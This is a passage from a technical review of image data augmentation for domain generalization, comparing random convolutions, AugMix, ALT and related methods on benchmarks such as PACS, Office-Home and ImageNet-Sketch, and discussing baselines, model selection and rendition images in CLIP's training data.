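where $s$ measures how elephant-like the outline is and $t$ how elephant-like the skin is. A positive score means "elephant". Ordinary training might settle on $w_s = 1$ and $w_t = 2$, because skin is a reliable cue in photographs. A typical photograph with $s = 1$ and $t = 1$ scores 3. A sketch with the same outline, but with white paper where the skin should be, might have $t = -1$. It scores −1, and the classifier gets it wrong.

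Suppose an augmentation varies $t$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and keeps $s$ fixed. A consistency loss penalises the difference between the scores of two versions, which is $w_t(t_1 - t_2)$. The penalty disappears only when $w_t$ is zero, and the classifier then has to rely on the outline. With $w_s = 3$, the photograph and the sketch both score 3. The augmentation never covered the sketch, since no training image had a value of $t$ near −1, but it removed the dependence on $t$ that caused the mistake.

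The example relies on the model being linear, so that a cue that doesn't matter between 0.5 and 1.5 doesn't matter anywhere. A neural network isn't linear, and can learn to ignore texture within the range of its training images but still react to texture outside it, such as blank paper. Coverage then matters again, and more extreme variation should help. The example also assumes that the outline is the same in the sketch. If the artist has drawn it so differently that $s$ falls below zero, ignoring the skin won't help.

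Several results fit this explanation. Random filters made AlexNet classify by shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, and in the PACS controls, unpredictable colour helped more than a realistic edge image. Xu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-R, whose paintings, toys and embroideries mostly have textures of their own. The replacement variant raised accuracy there from 33.1% to 37.4%, compared with a gain of almost nine points on ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes fell from 88.2% to 83.7%, as one would expect if the network had stopped using a cue that works well in photographs.

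None of this proves that invariance is the full explanation. Random filters sometimes exaggerate edges or flatten shading, and these images may resemble sketches in some of the network's features even if they look nothing like sketches to a person. Mintun and colleagues developed the minimal sample distance for corruptions, and applying it to sketches could help separate the two explanations.

### Cartoons are harder

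Cartoons are harder than sketches for most methods that train on photographs, even though cartoons keep colour and often a background. In Gokhale and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 23.6% on cartoons and 29.1% on sketches, and the best version of ALT reached 43.5% and 55.2%. Heidari and colleagues' method scored 55.9% on cartoons, almost 14 points below its result on sketches.

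Cho and Chunara's results separate how hard the images are from how much augmentation helps. Their ordinary AlexNet did about equally well on cartoons (42.7%) and sketches (42.0%). Random operations with weight averaging added 28 points on sketches but only five on cartoons. RandAugment without the averaging slightly lowered accuracy on cartoons.

A plausible reason is that a sketch mostly removes information, while a cartoon replaces it with something misleading. A cartoon elephant may be pink, stand on two legs and have a head as large as its body. Ignoring colour helps a network with the pink skin, but relying more on shape doesn't help with the posture and proportions, because the shape has changed too. Random filters preserve shapes by design, and AugMix's operations distort the whole picture evenly, so neither exposes the network to such changes during training. ALT can't redraw an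 animal either, so it is unclear why it beats RandConv by about six points on cartoons.

This is evidence against treating "photograph to sketch" as the extreme case of a large semantic shift. How different two domains look to a person is a poor predictor of how much an augmentation will help.

### The training domain matters

A network trained on other drawings recognises the same sketches much more accurately. In Gokhale and colleagues' experiments, a network using RandConv reached 50.5% accuracy on sketches after training on photographs, 60.5% after art paintings and 72.9% after cartoons. An ordinary network trained on cartoons reached 60.7%, higher than any of their methods trained on photographs. Cartoons have outlines, flat areas and free proportions, so they supply several of the changes that the augmentations can't.

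Training on several domains also helps, and augmentation can improve accuracy further. When Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS, its accuracy on sketches was 62.1% with ordinary training and 84.2% with random convolutions in both the ImageNet pretraining and the PACS training.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) provides similar evidence for CLIP, a type of network that learns from images and their captions. It compares the effects of adding different domains to the training data. Adding clipart helped most with recognising sketches, and adding sketches helped most with recognising clipart, which suggests that the network uses similar features for both. However, when clipart was the test domain, adding infographics and quickdraw images after the more useful domains slightly reduced performance.

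*Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) starts a network's training with line drawings. It reports that the resulting features are compact, capture structure and carry over to several other tasks. This is the reverse of the usual problem of going from photographs to sketches, but it suggests that drawings are useful training data even when the final task involves other images.

CLIP networks often do well on sketches, but much of this success comes from the drawings, paintings and other renditions in their training data rather than from the large number of photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed such renditions from a web collection of image and caption pairs, leaving 57 million natural images. CLIP networks trained on these images did much worse on renditions, including those in ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet.

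## When more variety or stronger consistency does harm

Training with random filters helps a network recognise sketches because it makes the network rely less on colour and texture. The same training can make the network worse when colour and texture distinguish the classes.

### Alterations that hide the class

Hendrycks and colleagues made their recoloured bird by swapping a photograph's colour histogram (how often each shade occurs). If the bird then looks like another class but keeps its old label, the network trains on a wrong label. AugMix does not include this operation. A single picture also doesn't show how often such errors happen or how much harm they do.

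More often, an alteration leaves the label correct but removes evidence that the network could have used. Average accuracy can hide the damage, since earlier studies found that the augmentation with the best average accuracy on ImageNet can reduce accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined the affected classes using better annotations that allow several correct labels per image. Most of these classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine details. Augmentation shifted the network's predictions from one related class to another.

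Many of the reported losses therefore come from the labels. If a photograph shows a monitor on a desk and its only label is "desk", "monitor" counts as a mistake. But some losses remained even with the better annotations. Kirichenko and colleagues then varied the augmentation by class, which improved accuracy on the classes that had been harmed.

Random filters also did worse than ordinary training on brain tumour images in Diaz and colleagues' tests. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained a network to detect breast cancer in mammograms with AugMix's consistency loss, but used high-contrast copies of the scans as the altered versions. The network's probabilities became more accurate on high-contrast scans and less accurate on ordinary ones. Contrast between tissues may help to identify a tumour, but the researchers did not test whether this explained the lower accuracy on ordinary scans.

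Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, measured the value of one cue, the habitat that a background reveals. They used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and recordings of bird calls, which they converted into images. In the photographs, the background differs from camera to camera and most of its details are irrelevant, but the habitat helps identify the species, since an African elephant is very unlikely to turn up in a Guatemalan forest. They pasted each animal either onto any background or only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. For the bird calls, they used background recordings either from all regions or only from the same region.

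| Training | Wildlife cameras | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that preserve the habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

These are macro F1 scores (per-species scores from 0 to 100, averaged across species) on cameras and microphones absent from training. Removing the habitat cue lowered the scores by 1.8 and 4.1 points, but the indiscriminate version still did better than no augmentation. On microphones used in training, the two versions scored about the same (76.0 and 75.6), so testing only on those would not have revealed the drop.

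Gao and colleagues also derive this cost for a linear model. Let $V$ be the part of the label's variance that comes from the habitat, and let $\gamma^2$ be the variance of the features between domains divided by their variance within a domain. The best possible model has an error of $V/(1+\gamma^2)$ from this source, because it can only infer the habitat from noisy features. A model that ignores everything that varies between domains has an error of $V$. The difference is

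$$V - \frac{V}{1+\gamma^2} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,V$$

With $\gamma^2 = 10$, the value in their simulations, the model loses 91% of $V$, however many domains it trains on. The error of ordinary training, however, falls as the number of domains grows. In a simulation with only 5,000 training examples, ignoring all these features was better than ordinary training when there were few domains and worse when there were many. Single-source training has only one domain, so strong randomisation is easier to justify there than with several sources.

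### When the consistency loss is too strong

Augmentation without a consistency loss lets a network use texture whenever it is informative. Suppose a network gives "elephant" a probability of 0.95 on a photograph and 0.70 on a randomly filtered copy. Both answers are right, and the extra confidence on the photograph is reasonable because the skin texture is visible there. A consistency loss still penalises the difference.

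Removing the dependence on skin from the simple classifier $f = w_s s + w_t t$, which scores an elephant's outline $s$ and skin $t$, helped it classify the sketch, whose outline was clear. The same change causes an error on a photograph of an elephant half hidden behind a tree, with $s = -0.5$ and $t = 1$. The original weights, $w_s = 1$ and $w_t = 2$, give a score of 1.5, which is correct. The weights after consistency training, $w_s = 3$ and $w_t = 0$, give −1.5, so the classifier misses the elephant.

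Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on PACS, training AlexNet on three domains and testing it on the fourth. These are the results for the blending variant of random convolutions:

| Domain held out | Ordinary training | RandConv | RandConv with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 86.8% | 86.6% | 81.8% |
| Art painting | 60.1% | 61.7% | 61.1% |
| Cartoon | 64.1% | 64.1% | 63.6% |
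| Sketch | 55.3% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Average | 66.6% | 70.5% | 69.6% |

The random filters alone had almost no effect on photographs. Adding the consistency loss raised accuracy by 2.3 points on sketches but lowered it by 4.8 points on photographs and reduced the average. The replacement variant followed the same pattern, with accuracy on photographs falling from 86.5% to 81.2%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the consistency loss suppressing the texture bias that AlexNet had acquired on ImageNet, which is useful on photographs. When they used the blending variant with the consistency loss in both stages, accuracy was 86.2% on photographs and 73.2% on sketches, so the drop is avoidable. This may be because a network needs many images to learn good substitutes for texture, and ImageNet has over a million while PACS has fewer than 10,000.

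The consistency loss may also have been too strong. Xu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10$ in their digit experiments and kept it for PACS. Colour doesn't indicate which digit an image shows, so a network loses little by ignoring it on digits. A smaller value might have preserved more accuracy on photographs. Consistency isn't harmful in general, since it improves results in AugMix.

### Helpful on one test, harmful on another

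Among the digit datasets, AugMix produced a large gain on USPS but losses on SVHN and MNIST-M. The losses are less certain than the gain, because ordinary training varied by about five points between runs on SVHN and four on MNIST-M. Gokhale and colleagues write that AugMix generalizes well to MNIST-M, but their table shows a loss.

The gain on USPS makes sense because USPS digits differ from MNIST's mainly in shape, and AugMix tilts, shears and shifts the training digits. None of its operations puts a coloured background behind a digit, which explains why it didn't help on MNIST-M or SVHN. It is less clear why it did harm there. The network may have become better at recognizing white strokes on black, but also more dependent on them.

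Random convolutions have the opposite strengths on digits, but they did badly on Office-Home. Gokhale and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of its four domains in turn and tested it on the other three. Each column below gives the average for one test domain:

| Training | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5% | 42.6% | 63.2% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
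| RandConv | 49.0% | 45.1% | 61.6% | 64.3% | 55.0% |
| AugMix | 54.5% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 58.4% |
| RandConv and AugMix | 48.7% | 44.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| ALT with AugMix | 54.9% | 49.6% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 59.5% |

RandConv helped only on clipart, where flat colours often replace natural surfaces. It did worse than ordinary training on the other three domains, and the largest single drop, from 63.1% to 57.6%, was for a network trained on real-world photographs and tested on art. Recognising everyday objects may also depend more on colour and material than recognising the seven classes in PACS does.

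Combining RandConv with AugMix gave a lower average than either method alone, so combining two sets of transformations doesn't necessarily improve results. AugMix combined with ALT, which searches for difficult transformations, gave the best average. This combination's lead over AugMix alone comes almost entirely from clipart, and AugMix alone was slightly better on product and real-world images. Gokhale and colleagues used their PACS settings without tuning, so a weaker version of RandConv might have done less harm.

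Xu and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they added a standard set of augmentations to random convolutions. The added augmentations raised the average from 72.9% to 74.6% on digits but lowered it from 70.5% to 69.6% on PACS.

An augmentation that works well on one collection of images can lower accuracy on another of the same general type. Gao and colleagues found that RandAugment, which applies random standard operations, did well on their wildlife photographs. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, tested it on Terra Incognita, another collection of wildlife photographs, with four camera locations and ten animal classes. When they trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 44.7% with RandAugment and 47.8% with only mild crops, flips and colour changes. On PACS, RandAugment had raised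 accuracy from 84.2% to 86.1%.

### Do random alterations undo each other?

Cho and Chunara propose that augmentations can also do harm by producing conflicting weight updates, whether or not any cues are lost. At each training step, the gradient determines how to change every weight in the network to reduce the loss on the current images. Training on one altered version of a photograph may increase a weight that training on another version decreases, so the second step partly cancels the first. Cho and Chunara call such pairs "evil twins" and argue that they make the network forget what it learned from earlier alterations.

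Their mathematical argument treats an alteration as a random change $\delta$ to the image. If $g$ is the gradient for the original image, the gradient for the altered one is approximately $g + M\delta$, where the matrix $M$ describes how the gradient responds to changes in the image. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures their agreement:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g^\top (g + M\delta)}{\|g\|\,\|g + M\delta\|}$$

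A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means they conflict. If $M\delta$ is at right angles to $g$, the cosine is 0.71 when the two are equally long and 0.32 when $M\delta$ is three times as long. More varied alterations therefore reduce agreement. But the numerator stays positive on average however large the alterations become, so we can't conclude from this that the gradients usually conflict.

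Cho and Chunara also trained a network on MNIST digits rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, trained it further on digits at another angle, and then tested it on the first angle again.

| Difference between the two angles | Weights with opposite gradient signs | Accuracy on the first angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 26% | 98.7% |
| 30° | 31% | 92.1% |
| 50° | 33% | 62.4% |
| 70° | 34% | 38.9% |
| 90° | 34% | 25.2% |

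Forgetting increased with the disagreement between gradients. But between 50 and 90 degrees, the disagreement barely changed while accuracy fell by another 37 points, so the sign of the gradient explains only part of the effect.

They tested two remedies on networks trained with RandAugment. One was replay, a standard method against forgetting, which stores some earlier altered images and trains on them again. The other was their weight averaging, which takes the 80% of weights that have changed most and moves them halfway back to their earlier values. The PACS networks trained only on photographs. The networks in the other rows also trained on a single domain, and their figures are averages over the remaining domains.

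| Test | Ordinary | RandAugment | With replay | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS art | 54.4% | 49.1% | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| PACS cartoon | 42.7% | 41.8% | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| PACS sketch | 42.0% | 57.5% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| Digits | 49.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Office-Home | 53.9% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.5% |
| VLCS | 76.9% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 20.6% | 23.2% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

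RandAugment alone did worse than ordinary training in four of the seven rows. With weight averaging, it did better than ordinary training in all four, so weight averaging clearly helps in these tests. The evidence that it helps by preventing forgetting is much weaker.

In the rotation experiment, the network is never trained on the first angle again, whereas RandAugment draws new operations for every image, so each kind of alteration recurs throughout training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image at once, the networks did well on all eight.

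Replay addresses forgetting more directly than weight averaging does, but it produced only between a tenth and two fifths of the improvement. It also required storing more than half of the altered images. If forgetting were the main problem, replay should probably have helped more.

Weight averaging can also help for other reasons. Cho and Chunara mention that it smooths the loss surface and acts somewhat like an ensemble of networks. Averaging all the weights gave 57.0% on PACS, compared with 58.4% for their selective version, so the selection mattered little. (The PACS and digits columns in that comparison appear to be swapped.) With the augmentation procedure unchanged, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues raised mean accuracy over five benchmarks from 65.2% to 67.0% by using a running average of the network's weights.

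Cho and Chunara don't report a control run that uses ordinary training with weight averaging and no RandAugment. If averaging improved that network just as much, conflicts between random alterations would not be the explanation. Their study therefore supports using weight averaging but doesn't establish why RandAugment fell short.

### How much variety is too much?

The usual advice is to vary augmentations without moving too far from the original images. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) measured both properties for many augmentations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Affinity is how close the altered images stay to the original distribution, as judged by a trained network, and diversity is how hard the altered images are to learn. Neither predicted accuracy well by itself, and the best augmentations balanced the two. Even a poor augmentation sometimes became useful if it was turned off at the right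 point in training. *DivAug* (2021) also found a trade-off between the two properties to some extent, but left open how best to balance them.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a bound that makes the trade-off more precise. It limits the average gap between a network's loss on new, unaltered images and its loss on the altered training images:

$$\text{gap} \le R\left(\sqrt{2\,KL(P \,\|\, P_{aug})} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{m}} + \text{sensitivity}\right)$$

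$P$ is the distribution of the original images, $P_{aug}$ is the distribution of the altered images, and $R$ reflects how widely the loss can vary. The first term grows as the alterations move the images away from the originals. In the second term, $I(S;W)$ measures how much information the trained weights $W$ contain about the training set $S$ of $m$ images, so it is large when the network memorises those images. The third term measures how much the weights depend on the particular alterations drawn. Stronger alterations can reduce memorisation but can also increase the other two terms, so moderate alterations should work best.

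If training uses the unaltered image with probability $p$, the divergence in the first term, $KL(P \,\|\, P_{aug})$, can't exceed $\ln(1/p)$, however extreme the other images are. With $p = 0.5$, as in the replacement variant of RandConv, the limit is 0.69. Keeping originals in the training set is thus an easy way to protect accuracy on familiar images.

The bound is less useful for choosing augmentation strength when test images come from an unfamiliar domain. Those images would replace $P$ in the first term, and stronger augmentation might then bring $P_{aug}$ closer to them. The best strength depends on test images that the developer hasn't seen.

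Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried to avoid choosing one strength for all images. They widened the range of standard operations and let the network decide, image by image, whether to use the strong version $\tilde{x}$ or a mild one. The decision depends on a score:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{now}(\tilde{x}) - \lambda\,\ell_{avg}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\ell_{now}$ is the loss of the current network, and $\ell_{avg}$ is the loss of a network whose weights are a running average of the earlier ones. The averaged network changes more slowly and is used to check whether the object is still recognisable. Training uses the strong version if its score is at least as high as the mild version's. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the mild version has $\ell_{now} = 0.2$ and $\ell_{avg} = 0.1$, which gives a score of 0.05. A strong version with losses of 1.2 and 0.5 scores 0.35, so the method accepts it as difficult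 but recognisable. A strong version with losses of 2.5 and 3.0 scores −0.25, so the method rejects it.

Widening the range without this check raised mean accuracy on unseen domains from 64.7% to 65.0% but lowered it on familiar domains from 84.4% to 84.0%. With the check, accuracy was 65.2% on unseen domains and 84.5% on familiar ones. Rejecting extreme images therefore recovered the loss on familiar domains, but it improved accuracy on unseen ones by only 0.2 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

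## How far the comparisons between methods can be trusted

Much of the dispute over fixed and learned transformations rests on tables of benchmark scores, and authors often copy some of the rows from earlier papers. Such a table is informative only if the networks were trained similarly. On PACS, training differed enough to change which method appears best.

### The same benchmark with different baselines

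Gokhale and colleagues, who developed ALT, and Choi and colleagues, who developed Pro-RandConv, both trained a ResNet-18 on one PACS domain at a time and tested it on the other three. Each column below names the training domain:

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Gokhale and colleagues) | 68.8% | 70.0% | 38.9% | 39.4% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary (Choi and colleagues) | 74.6% | 73.4% | 56.3% | 48.3% | 63.2% |
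| RandConv (Gokhale and colleagues) | 69.6% | 67.9% | 49.8% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| RandConv (Choi and colleagues) | 76.9% | 76.5% | 62.5% | 54.1% | 67.5% |
| ALT with RandConv | 74.0% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| ALT with AugMix | 75.7% | 77.4% | 55.1% | 50.7% | 64.7% |
| Pro-RandConv | 77.0% | 78.5% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |

The two results for ordinary training are almost nine points apart, which is more than RandConv adds in either paper (about six points in one and four in the other). With photographs as the training domain, Choi and colleagues' ordinary network (56.3%) did better than the best version of ALT (55.7%). With cartoons as the training domain, RandConv lowered the result by two points in one paper and raised it by three in the other.

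Pro-RandConv has the higher score, but ALT with AugMix gains more over its own baseline (10.4 points against 5.7). Neither result is enough to tell which method is better. A strong baseline leaves less room for improvement, and a weak one may be due to poor training settings that augmentation partly makes up for.

Copied results make the comparisons even less reliable. Both tables include JiGen, which also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles, SagNet, which tries to separate style from content, and the pixel-level method of Volpi and colleagues. Their averages are identical in both papers (54.6%, 61.9% and 58.7%), so they evidently come from the same source. The results for ordinary training differ, however, so all three methods beat it in Gokhale and colleagues' table but lose to it in Choi and colleagues'. Pro-RandConv's large lead over them is therefore weak evidence that it is a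 better method.

A third set of results, from the paper on PAPT, the text-to-image method, differs even more. Xu, Cheng and colleagues report 46.6% for a ResNet-18 trained only on the original images, nearly 17 points below Choi and colleagues' figure. The PAPT paper's table also swaps two of Pro-RandConv's scores, listing its result for training on photographs under sketches and vice versa. Because of this mistake, PAPT seems to lead by five points when the training images are photographs. With the scores in the right columns, Pro-RandConv is slightly ahead there (62.9% to 62.1%), and PAPT's lead for training on sketches grows to 23 points.

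A stronger network doesn't always score higher when the results come from different papers. AlexNet is older and weaker than ResNet-18, yet Cho and Chunara's ordinary AlexNet, trained on photographs, classified 42.0% of sketches correctly, compared with 29.1% for Gokhale and colleagues' ResNet-18. The AlexNet also scored 19 percentage points higher on cartoons, but ten points lower on art.

On VLCS, Pro-RandConv averages 53.4% with a ResNet-18, six points below the PAPT paper's figure for ordinary training. This gap between results from two different papers does not show that random convolutions do serious harm, just as the comparison on PACS does not show the opposite.

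### What might explain the gap

The three papers document some of their settings for PACS:

| | Gokhale and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Xu, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 2,000 steps | 50 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Images per step | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Choice of checkpoint | not stated | best on held-out images from the training domain | not stated |
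| Runs | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ordinary training, average | 54.3% | 63.2% | 46.6% |

An average PACS domain has about 2,500 images, so 50 epochs with 64 images per step is roughly 1,950 steps. Choi and colleagues therefore updated their networks about as often as Gokhale and colleagues did, but with twice as many images per update and a quarter of the learning rate. Smaller and less noisy updates probably preserve more of what a network learned in pre-training, which would help on unfamiliar domains.

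This can't be the whole explanation, because Xu, Cheng and colleagues report the same training length, batch size and learning rate as Choi and colleagues but got a much lower result. Other possible causes include how the images were split into training and validation sets, how the checkpoint was chosen, and the crops, flips and colour changes that many training programs apply by default. The papers don't give enough detail to tell which of these are responsible.

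Other experiments show that such choices can matter this much. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, changed only the optimiser. For a ResNet-50 trained on single PACS domains, ordinary training averaged 49.5% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 64.3% with Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight) and 69.5% with GENIE, their own optimiser. Results therefore varied by 20 points without any new augmentation. On VLCS, SGD did better than Adam, by 60.4% to 56.2%, so neither standard optimiser is better on every dataset.

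Some of SGD's deficit came from unfinished training. When Cho and colleagues trained on several Office-Home domains, accuracy with SGD rose from 51.3% after 5,000 steps to 63.9% after 15,000, while accuracy with Adam rose only from 63.6% to 65.2%. Adam's lead shrank from 12.3 points to 1.3, so stopping the comparison at 5,000 steps would exaggerate its advantage.

Their results also contain an accidental measurement of noise. CORAL, another method in the table, matches the statistics of features between training domains, so it should have no effect when there is only one. With Adam and SGD, its single-source scores are indeed identical to those of ordinary training. With GENIE, the two differ by 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the benchmark. This difference is presumably variation between runs, and it is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

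### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Every training run involves choices, such as the learning rate, the strength of the augmentation and the checkpoint to keep. Normally, researchers make them by measuring accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. In domain generalization, that measurement can point the wrong way. Gokhale and colleagues' detailed results for networks trained on photographs illustrate this:

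| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Average on the three unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 99.5% | 46.2% |
| ALT with AugMix | 99.3% | 55.1% |
| ALT alone | 99.1% | 54.3% |
| ALT with RandConv | 98.9% | 55.2% |
| RandConv and AugMix | 98.4% | 48.6% |
| RandConv | 96.4% | 49.8% |

Someone who picked the method with the best accuracy on photographs would choose AugMix, which was the worst of the six on unseen domains. Someone who applied the same rule to Choi and colleagues' experiments would choose ordinary training over RandConv, because RandConv lowered accuracy on the training domain from 95.4% to 92.8%.

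Choosing by accuracy on the test domain avoids this problem, but the test then no longer measures performance on an unseen domain. Researchers can hold out a domain for validation only if they have several training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made model selection a central issue with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). Their test suite, DomainBed, applies the same data splits, search for settings and selection rules to every method. They found that properly tuned ERM did about as well as the specialised methods. In the results that Cho and colleagues collected, mostly from DomainBed, ERM averaged 68.9% over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Eleven other methods ranged from 67.6% to 70.2%, and seven of them did worse than ERM.

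That described the field fairly in 2021, but it is now out of date. GENIE reached 72.6% on the same four benchmarks, following DomainBed's protocol. In the multi-source comparison by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, which adds DomainNet, ERM averaged 63.9%, two methods from 2024 averaged 67.9% and 68.3%, and PAPT averaged 69.6%. The finding was also about training on several domains. With only one training domain, ERM has less variety to learn from, and RandConv beat it on average in both PACS tables.

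Model selection remains a problem. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) notes that most work still pools validation images from the training domains and keeps the model that scores best on them. It proposes a selection measure that includes the distance between domains as well as the classification error. This measure needs at least two training domains, so it can't be used in the single-source case.

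Efthymiadis and colleagues offer a substitute for that case. They alter held-out images from the training domain with 76 standard augmentations, sorted into ten groups. Each image appears ten times, once with a random augmentation from each group, and the validation set is the same for all methods. If training also uses these augmentations, the validation images would contain changes the network was trained on. To avoid this, the developer trains with half of the groups and validates with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores.

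The experiments covered seven combinations of dataset and network, with 4,500 trained models in all. Choosing with the altered images gave over 98% of the accuracy that choosing with the test set itself would have given. For choosing between methods, this was a relative improvement of 15.4% over ordinary validation. If the best available method scored 60% on the test domain, the altered images would lead to one that scores about 59%, and ordinary validation to one that scores about 51%. For choosing the learning rate, the improvement was only 1.6%.

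Validating on synthetic changes is probably the best tool available to someone with a single training domain, but it has the same weakness as augmentation itself. It could favour the wrong method if the real change is of a different kind. It may also overrate methods whose operations resemble those in the validation set, even when no operation appears by name in both, as happened with AugMix and motion blur.

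### Is the test domain really unseen?

PACS experiments almost always start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so "single-source" means training on one PACS domain plus about 1.3 million ImageNet images, nearly all of them photographs. A network trained on the PACS sketches and tested on the photographs is therefore tested on the kind of image used in its pretraining.

ImageNet also contains drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes a classifier that sorts pictures into natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) and ambiguous cases. By a strict standard, at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images (about 5,000) are renditions. By a looser one, the share is 1.2% (about 15,000), which is more images than PACS contains in total. These shares are small, but networks can learn a lot from rare examples, as Mintun and colleagues found with noise. The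 digit tests don't have this problem because they use small networks that start from random weights.

Models trained on web images are exposed to many more renditions. By the same strict standard, 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, a set of 200 million captioned web images, are renditions, or about 16 million. Wang and colleagues intended ImageNet-Sketch, whose images also come from the web, as a new domain for models trained on ImageNet. Researchers still use it as a new domain for CLIP, even though CLIP trains on web images. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists it among the out-of-distribution tests.

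Two studies measured what happens when such images are missing from the training data, but their estimates differ widely because they removed different sets of images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) deleted web images that closely resembled particular test images and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell by a relative 10.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.8% on ImageNet-R, which suggested that near-copies explain little of CLIP's success. But around 11 million other renditions remained in the training set.

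The later study removed the whole domain. The researchers hand-labelled 19,000 web images and 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets to train and check their classifier. They then trained CLIP from scratch separately on three datasets: the images that the classifier confidently judged to be natural, a random sample of the same size, and a mixture in which 13 million renditions replaced the same number of natural images.

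| Training images (57 million each) | Natural test images | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

The rendition columns average seven test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and five domains of DomainNet. Without renditions in training, CLIP lost nearly half of its accuracy on renditions and almost none on natural images. This is strong evidence because the mixed training set has the same size and comes from the same web collection as the natural-only set. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that collecting more photographs would close the gap. Natural images did help somewhat, since a network trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach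 a given accuracy.

The cleaned test sets also matter for older results, because at least 5% of the images in several standard test sets, including DomainNet's "real" domain, are in the wrong domain. A network trained on the "real" domain has therefore seen some drawings, so its score on DomainNet's sketches may be slightly too high.

The same question applies even more to text-to-image generators. Xu, Cheng and colleagues don't test PAPT with a generator trained only on photographs, so their results show that a generator is a good way to bring outside knowledge into training, but not that it can reach domains missing from the generator's own training data. Even with this outside knowledge, PAPT's average accuracy on DomainNet was only about 50%.

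### Augmentation on top of large pre-trained models

The evidence for AugMix and random convolutions comes mainly from networks trained from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether either method still improves a model such as CLIP.

Augmentation still helps when the network is larger. When Choi and colleagues trained on three PACS domains and tested on sketches, RandConv raised accuracy from 68.4% to 77.9% with a ResNet-18 and from 73.7% to 81.7% with a ResNet-50. But the choice between augmentations may matter less as networks improve. When the networks were trained on a single PACS domain, Pro-RandConv's lead over RandConv shrank from 1.9 points with AlexNet to 1.4 with ResNet-18 and 0.9 with ResNet-50.

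More varied pre-training data could make a bigger difference. Sixteen million renditions in the training set probably reduce a network's reliance on texture and colour more than random filters do. If so, augmentation should add little to CLIP's performance on drawings. It could still help in domains that are rare on the web, such as medical scans, or when fine-tuning on a single domain would otherwise erase some of what the model learned in pre-training.

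A researcher could use the CLIP models from the 2024 study to test directly whether augmentation substitutes for missing domains. The researcher would fine-tune the natural-only model and the random-sample model on the same photographs, each with and without AugMix, and test the four resulting models on sketches. If augmentation does substitute for missing domains, it should help the natural-only model more than the random-sample model.

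### A fairer comparison

A convincing test of fixed against learned transformations would need the following:

1. Every method starts from the same weights and runs in the same program, with the same default crops and flips. Nobody copies a score from another paper.
2. Every method, including ordinary training, gets the same budget for tuning its learning rate, optimiser, training length and augmentation strength. Weight averaging is either on for all of them or off for all of them.
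3. The choice of settings and checkpoints relies on altered images from the training domain, with augmentation types that no method in the comparison uses for training.
4. Each learned method has a random counterpart: ALT with zero search steps, and AdvST's operations at random strengths.
5. Methods with a web-trained generator compete separately from those that see only the training domain, and the pre-training data contain as few renditions as possible.
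6. The final test includes domains that played no part in the design of the methods. After years of development on PACS, its sketches hardly qualify.

The comparison would also need many more runs. With photographs as the training domain, Gokhale and colleagues' detailed results give 50.5% on sketches for RandConv and 56.0% for ALT with RandConv, with standard deviations of 9.0 and 2.0 points over five runs. The standard error of the difference is

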